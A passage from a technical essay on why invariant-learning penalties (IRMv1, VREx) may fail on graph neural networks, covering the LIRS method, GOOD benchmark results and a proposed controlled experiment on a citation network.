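*Learning Graph Invariance by Harnessing Spuriosity* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why IRM and VREx might fall short. Several invariant features may each predict the label well. Once a network has learned enough of them to fit the training data, neither method makes it learn the others. The network then fails on test examples where the features it learned are missing or hard to detect.

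For example, suppose a label with two equally common values depends on three features that always agree in training, and only one of them, chosen at random, is visible in each test example. A network that learned all three could classify every example correctly, while a network that learned only one would have to guess in the two thirds of cases where that feature is hidden, for an overall accuracy of about 67%.

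Yao and colleagues tested this on whole graphs, each containing three invariant subgraphs attached to a spurious base. They took test graphs that a network had classified correctly, removed two of the three invariant subgraphs at random, and measured how much the predicted probability of the correct class changed. A network that recognised all three subgraphs equally well should have shown almost no change. The average change, at two strengths of spurious correlation, was 0.36 and 0.32 for IRMv1, 0.32 and 0.31 for VREx, and 0.15 and 0.16 for their own method, LIRS.

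LIRS works in the opposite direction from IRM, by learning the spurious features first and then removing them:

1. Estimate which part of each graph is invariant, using a separate network that explains predictions.
2. Train an encoder whose representation of the graph shares as much information as possible with the other nodes and as little as possible with the invariant part.
3. Group the graphs of each class into clusters by these spurious representations.
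4. Use the clusters to remove spurious features from representations learned with ERM.

In a further test, LIRS was more accurate than ERM, IRM and VREx at every strength of spurious correlation. Yao and colleagues do not report ERM's results in the removal test. ERM might depend on just as few of the subgraphs, in which case the penalties would not be the cause of that dependence. Removing two subgraphs also produces a smaller graph than any seen in training, which could itself change the predictions.

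GOOD's larger node datasets show little sign of this problem. On the covariate split of Cora by word count, IRM's accuracy was within 0.2 points of ERM's on both ID and OOD test nodes. On the covariate split of Arxiv by year, it was within 0.05 points on both. A penalty that made the network drop some of its features would probably have changed at least one of these scores. Larger penalties may have done such damage, though, and been rejected for that reason during the hyperparameter search. Results at every value of λ would settle this, but the benchmarks report results only for the best value.

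### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Separating the explanations requires a dataset where each can be switched on and off. One option is to keep the edges of a large citation network such as ogbn-arxiv and generate new features and labels for its nodes. The spurious feature would agree with the label for 90% of training nodes on average and 10% of test nodes. The experiment would then vary three things independently:

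- **Depth.** The label depends on one or two rounds of averaging, and the network has one or two layers.
- **The gap between environments.** The spurious feature agrees with the label for 91% and 89% of nodes in the two training environments, or for 99% and 81%.
- **The number of invariant features.** The label depends on a single invariant feature, or on three that each predict it equally well.

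Every combination would need to be tested with ERM, IRMv1 and VREx at the full range of λ. A better measure than accuracy alone is how far accuracy falls when one feature's values are shuffled among the test nodes, which shows how much the network relies on that feature. Accuracy alone doesn't show this, because a network could drop the spurious feature and still score badly.

| Explanation | Expected result |
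|---|---|
| Message passing | IRMv1 and VREx drop the spurious feature only when the network has the right depth |
| Similar environments | They drop it only when the gap is wide, whatever the depth |
| Partial invariant features | They drop it, but depend on fewer of the three invariant features than ERM does |

More than one explanation could be right. For instance, the penalties might work only with both the right depth and a wide gap. Fixing either problem alone would then achieve nothing, and earlier studies that changed one thing at a time would have missed the effect.

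Two control runs would also help. The first would use a network that ignores the edges and labels that depend only on a node's own features. If IRMv1 and VREx still failed with the narrow gap, message passing could not be the cause. The second would delete all edges between the two training environments, since message passing across those edges can make the environments look alike.

The test set would have to be large enough to detect small effects. At 60% accuracy, a test set of 10,000 independent nodes gives a standard error of about half a point, compared with almost six points for the 70 OOD test nodes in the covariate split of CBAS.
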